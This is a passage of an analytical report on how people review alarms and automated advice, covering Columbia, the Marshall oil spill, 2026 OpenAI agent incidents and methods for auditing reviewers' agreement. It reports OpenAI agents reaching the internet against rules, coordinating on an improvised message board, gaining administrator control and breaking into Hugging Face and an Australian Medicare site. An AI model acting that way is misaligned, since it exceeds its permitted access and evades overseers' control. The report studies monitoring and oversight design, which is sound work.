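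Hindsight is a bigger problem for judgements about what people should have understood. Someone who knows that Horizon was faulty will read an ambiguous email from 2003 as a clear warning, though its recipient saw it among hundreds of others. Witnesses also have reasons to misremember. Williams noted that many of them were very reluctant to accept that Post Office staff had known Horizon could produce errors. A person who raised a vague doubt may also recall it later as a firm objection.

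Documents from the time, such as Ismay's report, the 2014 legal advice and Palmen's memo, are better evidence because they record what their writers thought before anyone knew how the affairs would end. But they reached the public through a search for what went wrong, and investigators had less reason to look for equally serious warnings that proved mistaken. An organisation that logged every warning on arrival, including those it rejected, could later count how many had been right.

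## Accident investigations and the AI incidents of 2026

Engineering accidents often leave a better record of ordinary decisions than the Post Office and benefits affairs did. Control rooms record telephone calls and mission managers keep minutes, so investigators can often establish who saw a warning and what they did next. But accident investigations, like public inquiries, mostly cover decisions that ended badly.

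### Requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

The space shuttle *Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a NASA case study (2013), the piece measured 21 to 27 inches by 12 to 18 inches and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but the film didn't show exactly where the foam had hit or what damage it had done. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel, found that the foam had critically damaged the front edge of the wing.

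During the flight, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. In its account, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, received the first request and agreed to explore it. When Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that somebody was seeking pictures, she asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for them, and none claimed one. She stopped the request without asking the leaders of the engineering team assessing the damage.

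The engineers needed pictures to find out how serious the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. The Board concluded that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers would normally have had to prove that it was safe. Rodney Rocha, a senior engineer on the assessment team, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command.

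Continuing the mission seemed reasonable to the managers because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and all of them had come home. Ham also believed that the crew could do little about a damaged wing, so pictures seemed pointless. At the Board's request, NASA later examined that belief and judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

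Even a sceptical manager had reason to ask for pictures. If she put the chance of fatal damage at 1 in 100 and the chance of a successful rescue at one half, asking for them meant a 1 in 200 chance of saving seven people, while the crew would lose some time on their experiments. But nobody had to make this comparison, because the mission would continue without pictures unless someone proved they were needed.

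The Board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam, according to a passage quoted in Spaceflight Now. That judgement covers years of budgets and schedules as well as the refusal to get the pictures. Declaring foam dangerous would have threatened later launches, which NASA needed to finish its part of the International Space Station on time.

### The damage model

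The engineers also had a computer model called Crater, which predicted how deeply a piece of debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. It predicted some holes deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium wing to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had usually predicted more damage than occurred in tests, and because it did not account for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile, which they expected to stop the foam.

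Both points were true, but they were weak evidence about a piece of foam this large. The tests had used pieces of up to about 3 cubic inches, and the Board estimated that the foam was about 400 times larger. A formula that overstates the damage from small fragments may still understate the damage from a large one. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this strike.

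Another formula, based on tests with ice, covered the carbon panels along the front of the wing. By this formula, ice striking at more than 15 degrees would break through. The engineers calculated that the foam might have struck one place at 21 degrees, but judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. After the accident, the Board fired a similar piece of foam at a panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

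The engineers were right to distrust Crater. It modelled the tiles, whereas the fatal damage was to a carbon panel, and the Board judged it inadequate for assessing damage from debris, according to the findings on Spaceflight Now. But the engineers or their managers were wrong to resolve the doubt in favour of continuing, when a photograph might have settled it. By the time the assessment reached Ham's team on 24 January, it had become a short statement that the strike posed no danger to the flight, with most of the uncertainty left out.

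### Seventeen hours of alarms

People rejected correct alarms after an oil pipeline ruptured in Marshall, Michigan. The Canadian company Enbridge operated the pipeline, Line 6B, from a control room in Edmonton. At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, near the end of a planned shutdown, the pipe broke open in a wetland. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), more than 17 hours passed before anyone discovered or addressed the rupture. In that time, Enbridge restarted the line twice.

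The NTSB's summary page, *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), estimates that 843,444 gallons escaped, and attributes 81 per cent of this, about 683,000 gallons, to oil that Enbridge pumped in during the restarts. If staff had left the line shut, about 160,000 gallons would have spilled.

The staff thought they were dealing with "column separation", a pocket of vapour that forms when the pressure falls and divides the oil in the pipe. Specialists monitored software that compares the oil entering a line with the oil leaving it. Vapour pockets make this software unreliable, so the specialists thought its alarms were false. Operators can clear a vapour pocket by pumping in more oil, but if a leak has caused the pressure to fall, pumping adds to the spill. The Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012) describes employees who thought they needed to pump more oil to restart the flow.

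Their explanation was plausible at first. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports three column separations on the line in the previous 12 months. It also quotes pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz as saying that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false.

However, the explanation should have become less convincing each time pumping failed. Suppose the chance of a rupture was 1 in 100 when the alarms began. Suppose also that pumping fails to restore normal pressure nine times in ten if the pipe has broken, but only one time in ten if it contains a vapour pocket. These last two figures are invented. After one failed restart, the chance of a rupture is

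(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3 per cent.

After a second failure, the probability of a leak is 45 per cent. That figure would be lower if one unusually persistent vapour pocket could have caused both failures, but the staff had much stronger evidence of a leak by morning than on Sunday evening.

### The ten-minute rule

Enbridge already required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. The NTSB explained that the rule followed a 1991 accident, in which staff in the same control room blamed their alarms on column separation and faulty instruments (quoted in The Tyee, 2012). They kept pumping into a broken pipe for more than an hour, spilling 1.7 million gallons in Grand Rapids, Minnesota.

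In 2010 the first restart alone lasted about an hour. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* quotes the agency's chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying that staff failed to follow their own shutdown procedures through three shifts. According to The Tyee, a regional manager who knew the history of the rule approved a third restart. Before it began, someone phoned Enbridge to report the spill. The Canadian regulator, the National Energy Board, puts the call at 11:17 on Monday morning.

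The manager had noted that nobody had called to complain about oil. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but none of those calls reached Enbridge. Like the Post Office managers who cited Horizon's record of convictions, the manager was reassured by a lack of contrary evidence without asking whether any would have reached the company.

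Continuing was the easy choice because the company had scheduled the shutdown around its deliveries, and restarting was the next item on the plan. Staff who blamed a vapour pocket could keep to that plan, whereas suspecting a leak meant closing valves, sending out crews and perhaps having to explain a search that found nothing. New shifts also inherited an explanation that their colleagues had already accepted. This account of the pressure is partly inference. The NTSB also blamed inadequate training, and staff who could not distinguish a leak from a vapour pocket might have made the same mistake without any pressure. But poor training is a less convincing reason for pumping past the ten-minute limit, because the limit existed for staff who could not tell the difference.

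The caseworker avoids trouble by agreeing with his software, whereas Enbridge's staff avoided it by rejecting the alarms, because stopping the pumps would have needed a great deal of explanation. The same person could appear too trusting in the caseworker's job and too sceptical at Enbridge. Someone who saw only the Enbridge case might diagnose algorithm aversion, while someone who expected people to defer to machines would have predicted that the alarms would lead staff to stop the pumps.

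### Alerts before the attack on Hugging Face

AI developers faced similar decisions in 2026. In July, AI models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, meaning they could use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

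OpenAI's technical report, published in August, shows that staff had seen several signs of trouble. The table follows the report's account.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The report describes no decision to stop |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the evaluation and a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
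| 5 July | Evidence that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and repaired it |
| 7 July | No new alert | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence of a link with Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation |

The strongest evidence that people saw an alert and set it aside is the decision of 27 June, two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Responders had investigated and found the right evaluation, and the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

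Staff did a good deal of work to contain the problem in early July, so "failed to act" is too simple a description. They then restarted the evaluations two days after discovering a serious compromise. At that point, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' messages, although one group of staff had seen the board in May and another had found it in June. Part of the failure was that information did not reach the people who could have used it, and a rule that made stopping easier would not have fixed that by itself.

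OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. They may have feared the consequences of interrupting it, or thought the activity was harmless because it seemed confined to a test environment. It is also unclear whether anyone disagreed. The word "required" suggests that only stopping needed a justification, but one word in a summary is weak evidence of how people reasoned.

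Outside investigators have not filled this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board during the main period and about 700 had joined the attack. They examined the agents' behaviour, but their task did not include reviewing OpenAI's own investigation or checking the claims in the company's report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

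After OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face, it stopped much more than one evaluation. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of research models involved, except for one version that they found and shut down later. OpenAI could presumably have halted the work in June too, but the reason to do so was not clear to everyone until July.

### The Medicare portal

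Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June while researching medical spending. The site published statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, so the incident is relevant for what staff did after they found out, rather than as a second case of staff dismissing an alarm.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents that a minister gave to the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack and a subsequent review of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, and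 staff did not see it until the following afternoon. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the delay occurred because the company wanted to gather more facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

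Some checking before a warning is sensible, because a false report would waste the time of the site's owner, Services Australia. But OpenAI's staff did not need to know everything the agent had done before telling Services Australia that something had gone wrong. Services Australia could have examined its own systems while OpenAI went on checking the agent's records. OpenAI treated saying nothing as the safe choice while it waited for a fuller account, but the weakness in the website remained and somebody else might have found it.

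The Australian government was slow as well. After OpenAI's email, another nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach. Services Australia spent part of that time confirming that the weakness was real. Checking made sense, because an inbox for public tip-offs probably receives many worthless messages. But this warning came from a company describing its own agent's conduct, and the agency could have passed it on unconfirmed.

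The government has started its own review of the breaches. The hearing and the documents establish the delay and OpenAI's explanation for it, but they don't show whether any employee argued for telling Australia sooner.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after it was flagged for worrying behaviour, but did not tell the police, The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police, according to Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws*.

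No official body appears to have made a finding on that decision. The province's privacy commissioner is investigating, and in October OpenAI asked a court to review an order to hand over documents. Canadian privacy regulators had already published findings about OpenAI, but those concern the data it used to train its models, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. The claim that some employees wanted to alert the authorities comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*.

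Whether a warning would have prevented the attack has also not been proven. In its lawsuit, the provincial government alleges that one telephone call could have prevented it (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). In November the departing attorney general asked the incoming government to confirm that it would continue the lawsuit (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*). A company that reported every disturbing conversation would send the police to many people who posed no danger, so the outcome alone doesn't show that staff's decision not to call the police was unreasonable when they made it. Until a court or regulator establishes what staff knew and what rule they applied, we can't conclude from the case why they didn't call.

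### What it took to stop

In the better-documented cases, one course of action continued unless somebody made a case against it.

| Case | What would happen if nobody objected | What an objector had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | The mission would continue without pictures | A "requirement" for pictures, which meant evidence of serious damage |
| Marshall | Staff would restart the line | In practice, that the alarms were genuine, despite a written rule to shut down when in doubt |
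| Hugging Face, 27 June | The evaluation would continue | Apparently, that stopping was required |
| Medicare portal | Australia would not learn of the breach | Enough facts for a report |

The table suggests that any organisation that asks people to review automated recommendations should ask what happens to a case if the reviewer raises no objection. If the system usually recommends that same result, managers should look for missed errors among the recommendations that reviewers accepted. If it recommends interrupting the usual course, as an alarm does, they should look for correct warnings among those that reviewers overrode. Some systems, such as the Home Office's GPS review tool, make both kinds of recommendation.

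The usual course may still be the right one. Most foam strikes had done no serious harm, and a pipeline that shut down for hours after every alarm would deliver little oil. Whether it is depends, as with bail, on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Under a new OpenAI rule, when an automated monitor raises a severe alert about an agent's behaviour, the company expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff continued because they did not think a stop was required, whereas under the new rule they would need a positive reason to continue.

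Suppose one in ten of the alerts that staff can't resolve in time is genuine. For every 100 of these alerts, the rule would cause 90 needless pauses and 10 necessary ones, so it would be worthwhile if ignoring a genuine alert did more than nine times as much harm as a needless pause. That seems very likely for an agent that might attack another company, but it may not be for a harmless experiment that sets off the monitor every night.

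OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the responders of 27 June had two weeks to act.

The new rule could fail as Enbridge's ten-minute limit did. That limit also required staff to stop when they were unsure, and it followed an accident almost identical to the one in Marshall. Staff avoided stopping by attributing each alarm to "column separation" and deciding they were sure it was false. OpenAI's responders could likewise declare an alert false on weak grounds, especially after weeks of needless pauses. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert, but this would not help when a tired engineer promptly answers that everything is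 fine.

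## Auditing agreement as well as disagreement

When an engineer wrongly dismisses an alert or a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation, usually nobody has a reason to check the record. To learn how often such mistakes happen, an organisation has to examine decisions that caused no visible trouble. It can review a random sample of them, plant deliberate errors, or change what reviewers must record and when.

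### Reading a random sample

Suppose an agency's software makes 10,000 recommendations in a year. Reviewers override 200 and accept 9,800, but 4 per cent of the accepted recommendations, or 392, are errors the reviewers missed. A quality team that reads only the overrides will find none of these errors. If the team also reads a random 200 of the accepted recommendations, it should find about eight.

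Another sample of 200 might have contained five errors or twelve, so the team can't conclude that the rate is exactly 4 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8 per cent, or between 200 and 750 missed errors in the year. That range is wide, but missed errors probably still outnumber wrong overrides, because reviewers made only 200 overrides in total.

The team would have to read 800 files to narrow the range to about 3 to 6 per cent. If it read 300 and found no errors, it could be fairly confident that the rate was below about 1 per cent, because a sample of that size would contain no errors only one time in twenty if the rate were 1 per cent. An error rate of 1 per cent would still affect 98 of the 9,800 people.

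If the team reads 200 files of each kind, it audits every override but only one in 49 ratifications. A reviewer would notice this, and agreeing with the system would still be safer for her. If the team instead drew 400 files at random from all 10,000 decisions, it would read about 8 overrides and 392 ratifications and find about 16 missed errors. The reviewer would then face the same chance of an audit whether she agreed with the system or overrode it.

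Eight overrides are too few to show whether overrides are usually sound. An agency with evidence of poor overrides, like the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, will want to read more of them. It could read all 200 overrides to learn from them but count only the 400 randomly selected cases in staff appraisals, though this works only if staff believe that the other cases won't count. The penalties would also have to match the harm, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model implies.

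Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose an auditor recognises seven in ten missed errors and wrongly faults 2 per cent of sound ratifications. In the sample of 200 ratifications, he would report about nine errors when there were actually eight, but nearly four of those he reported would be correct decisions. The agency's estimate of the number of errors would be close, but several reviewers would be criticised for sound work. A second auditor should therefore read any file the first one faults before anyone speaks to the reviewer.

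The team can't judge individuals from a sample this small. With 20 reviewers, it would read ten ratifications by each. If 12 per cent of a reviewer's ratifications were wrong, three times the average, more than a quarter of such audits would still find no errors by that reviewer.

If some mistakes do much more harm than others, the team can read a larger share of the files where the harmful ones might occur, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose 1,800 ratifications stopped a payment and 8,000 let one continue. The team reads 150 of the stopped payments and finds nine errors, and reads 50 of the continued payments and finds one. The estimated total is 6 per cent of 1,800 plus 2 per cent of 8,000, or 268 errors, which is 2.7 per cent of all the ratifications. Simply dividing the ten errors by the 200 files read would give 5 per cent,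 which is too high because the team read a larger share of the stopped payments, where errors were more common.

Home Office managers already check samples of both kinds of decision under one set of IPIC rules. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on hidden risks in AI systems, proposes checking the quality of overrides and whether reviewers could change outcomes. Evidence that such audits improve decisions is mostly indirect. The best of it comes from the cockpit experiments, where students who had to answer for all their decisions made fewer errors.

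*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, goes further and argues that people should stop approving actions one by one when there are too many to review properly. The software would act alone within limits that a named person sets and answers for, and staff would audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The paper claims this catches more errors than hurriedly approving everything. It limits the idea to actions the organisation can undo in time, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour, whereas stopping a woman's rent money is much harder to undo.

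### What the auditor should see

An auditor who knows that the reviewer and the software agreed can easily justify passing the file quickly. It would be better to give her only the facts of the case, ask what she would have done, and then compare her answer with the decision. Two people who each find 70 per cent of errors will together find 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²) if they work independently, but this gain shrinks as the second person relies more on the first.

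Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using a task modelled on breast X-rays. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images for rare targets alone and about 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors who couldn't see their partner's marks showed no sign of reduced effort. Those who could see the marks searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors, although they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

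The experiment shows that people search less when they can see a colleague's answer, but it doesn't show that they miss more. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people checking a document for mistakes spent less time and overlooked more of them when a very reliable colleague had checked it first. An auditor of good reviewers is in a similar position. Cymek also cites a study of real breast screening, in which the detection rate was marginally better and false alarms were slightly more common when second readers couldn't see the first reading.

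An override often comes with written reasons and a supervisor's signature, so hiding the reviewer's choice means removing both before the auditor opens the file. The auditor should probably see the reasons after giving her own answer, since two careful people can disagree about a difficult case without either being wrong.

### Planted threats at airports

Auditors of a good system spend most of their time reading sound decisions. An agency can avoid this waste by planting known errors in reviewers' queues. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 70 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. If a colleague catches 40, the difference between them could easily be due to luck.

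Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted threats.

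Planting fake threats may also improve detection. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well under 1 per cent. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and reviewers of accurate software probably miss errors for the same reason.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T or an O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in only a tenth of the ordinary displays. In one experiment with 81 students, adding displays with planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent, and false alarms remained rare. Detection improved by a similar amount whether or not students got feedback on the planted displays. Becker and colleagues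 conclude that the planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common.

When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. Caseworkers at an agency that planted only cases of mistaken identity might therefore get better at noticing shared names but keep missing wages from the wrong year.

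Evidence from real airports is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said the images made the work more engaging. But governments classify the performance data, so outsiders can check very little of this.

### Whether planted cases look real

A catch rate is misleading if reviewers can recognise a planted case. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 working screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had picked the images, 34 per cent showed a visual fault or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 per cent of images of loose items in a tray but 8 per cent of images of bags.

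If screeners had caught every odd-looking image, their catch rate on the others would have been about 82 per cent, so the overall rate of 88 per cent would be a modest overstatement. But screeners who learn to look for signs of a fake may also pay less attention to signs of a real threat.

An agency could make its planted cases more realistic by reusing errors from its random audits, with the names and dates changed. It would also have to include recommendations it knows are right, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about testing software that looks for security flaws, and calls for matching examples without flaws.

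### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose extending the idea to AI advice in general. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes its AI system give worse advice and checks whether staff follow it on problems they would have solved better alone. The drill resembles the fake scam emails that companies send to test employees. The organisation can edit the advice by hand or instruct the AI to give a convincing wrong answer. When given such an instruction, a chatbot that normally identified a heart defect gave a false diagnosis with a plausible explanation.

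Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. If she tried to send it, the software would block the email and tell her what she had missed. If she failed repeatedly, the organisation might offer her a course. If many doctors failed, it could redesign the task or, in an extreme case, remove the AI.

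Planting an error in one of every thousand drafts is cautious, but it provides very little information about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 40 emails a day would need about five working years to receive 50 planted errors. At one in a hundred, she would need about six months. But if the AI makes a real error once in 200 drafts, the higher rate would triple the number of errors she sees, and two thirds of them would be planted.

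This could make her trust the system too little. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who follows an algorithm less as she sees it make more mistakes. Their work is a mathematical model and a simulation based on the Dane County trial, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. Hunter and colleagues recommend a conversation after each drill to prevent overcorrection. The organisation could also promptly tell staff about every error it planted, so that they don't count it against the real system.

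Some drills are too dangerous to run on real cases. The benefits agency would have to make sure accepting a planted recommendation never stopped anyone's payments. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when they need the AI urgently, and would confine nuclear command drills to a training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor.

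### Reasons for both choices

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons when they agree with the system's output as well as when they disagree. If both choices required the same amount of writing, reviewers would no longer save effort by agreeing.

The time required depends on how much staff must write. In the agency with 10,000 cases, ten minutes of writing for each of the 200 overrides takes 33 hours a year. The same form for the 9,800 ratifications would take more than 1,600 hours, roughly one employee's working year. Writing a one-line reason for all 10,000 decisions, at half a minute each, would take 83 hours. Equal treatment therefore means, in practice, shortening the form for overrides.

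Short reasons easily become boilerplate. A caseworker who closes forty files a day could paste "evidence reviewed, recommendation appropriate" into every one. This would be worse than a blank box, because a supervisor might take it as proof that the caseworker had read the file. Reasons for agreeing are also easier to fake than reasons for disagreeing, since the caseworker can copy the software's explanation.

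A specific question would help more. The agency could require the caseworker to enter the address shown on the payroll record before deciding, which he can find only by opening the record. He would then have the evidence of the mix-up in front of him, and an auditor could check his answer in seconds. But the agency has to know in advance which fact matters. If the software had misread the dates of employment, a caseworker who copied the address correctly could still miss the error.

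Another possibility is to ask staff for a fuller explanation of a random tenth of all decisions, whether they accepted or overrode the recommendation. A thousand explanations of five minutes each would also take 83 hours. Staff would have no reason to accept a recommendation just to avoid the form. But the people who maintain the software would lose most of the explanations for overrides, which help them find faults.

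The antibiotics trial required written reasons for only one choice, so it can't show whether requiring them for both would make reviewers check more carefully or just write more.

### A decision before the advice

The agency could also make reviewers record a decision before they see the software's recommendation, then count how often they change their decision to match. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers use this "switch fraction" instead of simple agreement.

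*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments on delayed or selective AI advice, each with about 80 people. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI system answered the same question and was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

In the first experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically for half of the photographs, and participants had to ask for it for the rest. They asked only about a quarter of the time. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse if they had to ask. When it was wrong, they seemed to do slightly better, though that difference could have been due to chance. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

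In the second experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer and could also see a score for how similar the faces were, either automatically or on request. People who requested the score followed the advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also use correct advice less.

The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. Participants gave their own answer first and saw the AI's answer only if it was different. They could then change their answer. The table compares their mistakes, as shares of all decisions, with those of people who saw the AI's answer from the start.

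| | Advice shown from the start | Own answer first, advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant rejected its answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| AI wrong, participant saw its answer and followed it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| AI wrong, participant had already given the same answer and saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Participants who answered first ended up rejecting right answers less often. Kokje and colleagues state that these participants used correct advice less often, which is true of the cases where the advice appeared, but it appeared only when the participant had already disagreed with it. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI correctly contradicted it, the participant kept that answer 41 per cent of the time, as Tetlock's work on commitment would predict.

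The third row shows a flaw in the design. When a participant made the same mistake as the AI, their answers matched, so nothing prompted the participant to reconsider. As a result, participants ended up agreeing with about 38 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 28 per cent when they saw its advice from the start. Each arrangement included only three wrong AI answers per participant, so these percentages are rough. The small difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant.

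An agency that used this design would still need to audit cases where the reviewer's first answer matched the software's recommendation. It would also lose most of the time the software was meant to save, because reviewers would have to work out every case themselves. It could limit this loss by hiding the recommendation in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random. Reviewers might enter a careless first answer and wait to see whether the software's answer differed, so the agency would have to score the first answers too.

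The participants were members of the public with little at stake. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may be better suited to passport control or health care, where scepticism is valuable, than to low-risk work where speed matters. They also note that when software is much more accurate than people, rejecting its correct advice is a greater danger than accepting its errors.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

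A fair score counts both missed errors and needless overrides. Ibrahim and colleagues report that some researchers measure the two separately, while others add them together or take a ratio. An agency can weight each mistake by the harm it does. In the invented example below, the software is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases.

| | Overrides | Missed errors | Needless overrides | Harm if a missed error counts 4 and a needless override 1 | Harm if a missed error counts 1 and a needless override 4 |
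|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 50 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| Ann | 20 | 32 | 2 | 130 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 45 | 15 | 195 | 105 |
| Carla | 60 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 90 |

Ann and Ben have the same override rate, but Ann is much better at choosing what to reject. Carla is the best of the three if missed errors do more harm than needless overrides, but if needless overrides do more harm, she is worse than someone who accepts everything. A manager therefore can't rank them until the agency decides how bad each kind of mistake is.

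A target for the override rate would hide all of this. Since the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a manager might ask reviewers to override 5 per cent of its recommendations. A reviewer who rejected 50 cases at random would meet that target and still miss 47 or 48 of the 50 errors. If engineers then cut the software's error rate to 1 per cent, a reviewer could meet the target only by rejecting at least 40 sound recommendations.

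Changes to the software can also alter the override rate even if the reviewers' skill stays the same. Raji and Liu model a judge who can act on only a limited number of "high risk" warnings and follows the algorithm less as warnings become more common. If an agency lowered the score at which its software recommended action, overrides might rise only because staff were overloaded. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* more sensibly uses the override rate as an alarm, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its decisions.

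Seeded cases can supply the scores, but they contain a far higher share of errors than ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer misses 15 of 50 planted errors and wrongly rejects 3 of 100 recommendations that the agency knows are right. At the same rates, 10,000 ordinary cases with 200 wrong recommendations would produce 60 missed errors and 294 needless overrides, so needless overrides would be her more frequent mistake, although the seeded cases suggest the opposite. Three wrong rejections are too few to estimate her override rate with any precision, so the agency would need to test her on many more recommendations it knows are right before using the score in an appraisal.

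### Which measures have been used at work

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, most writing on human oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. The measures for auditing agreement have much the same weakness.

| Measure | Use in workplaces | Evidence about its effect |
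|---|---|---|
| Random audit of ratifications | Home Office managers check samples under one set of rules | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| Auditors who can't see the earlier decision | Some breast screening | Laboratory experiments and a small advantage in one screening study |
| Planted threat images | Airports in many countries | Laboratory experiments and a comparison of airports |
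| Reliance drills for AI advice | Proposed | An outline for a trial |
| Reasons for both choices | Proposed | A clinical trial of reasons for one choice only |
| Own decision before the advice | Recommended for high-risk work | Online and laboratory experiments with mixed results |
| Scores for both kinds of mistake, weighted by harm | Airports score missed threats | Models and worked examples |

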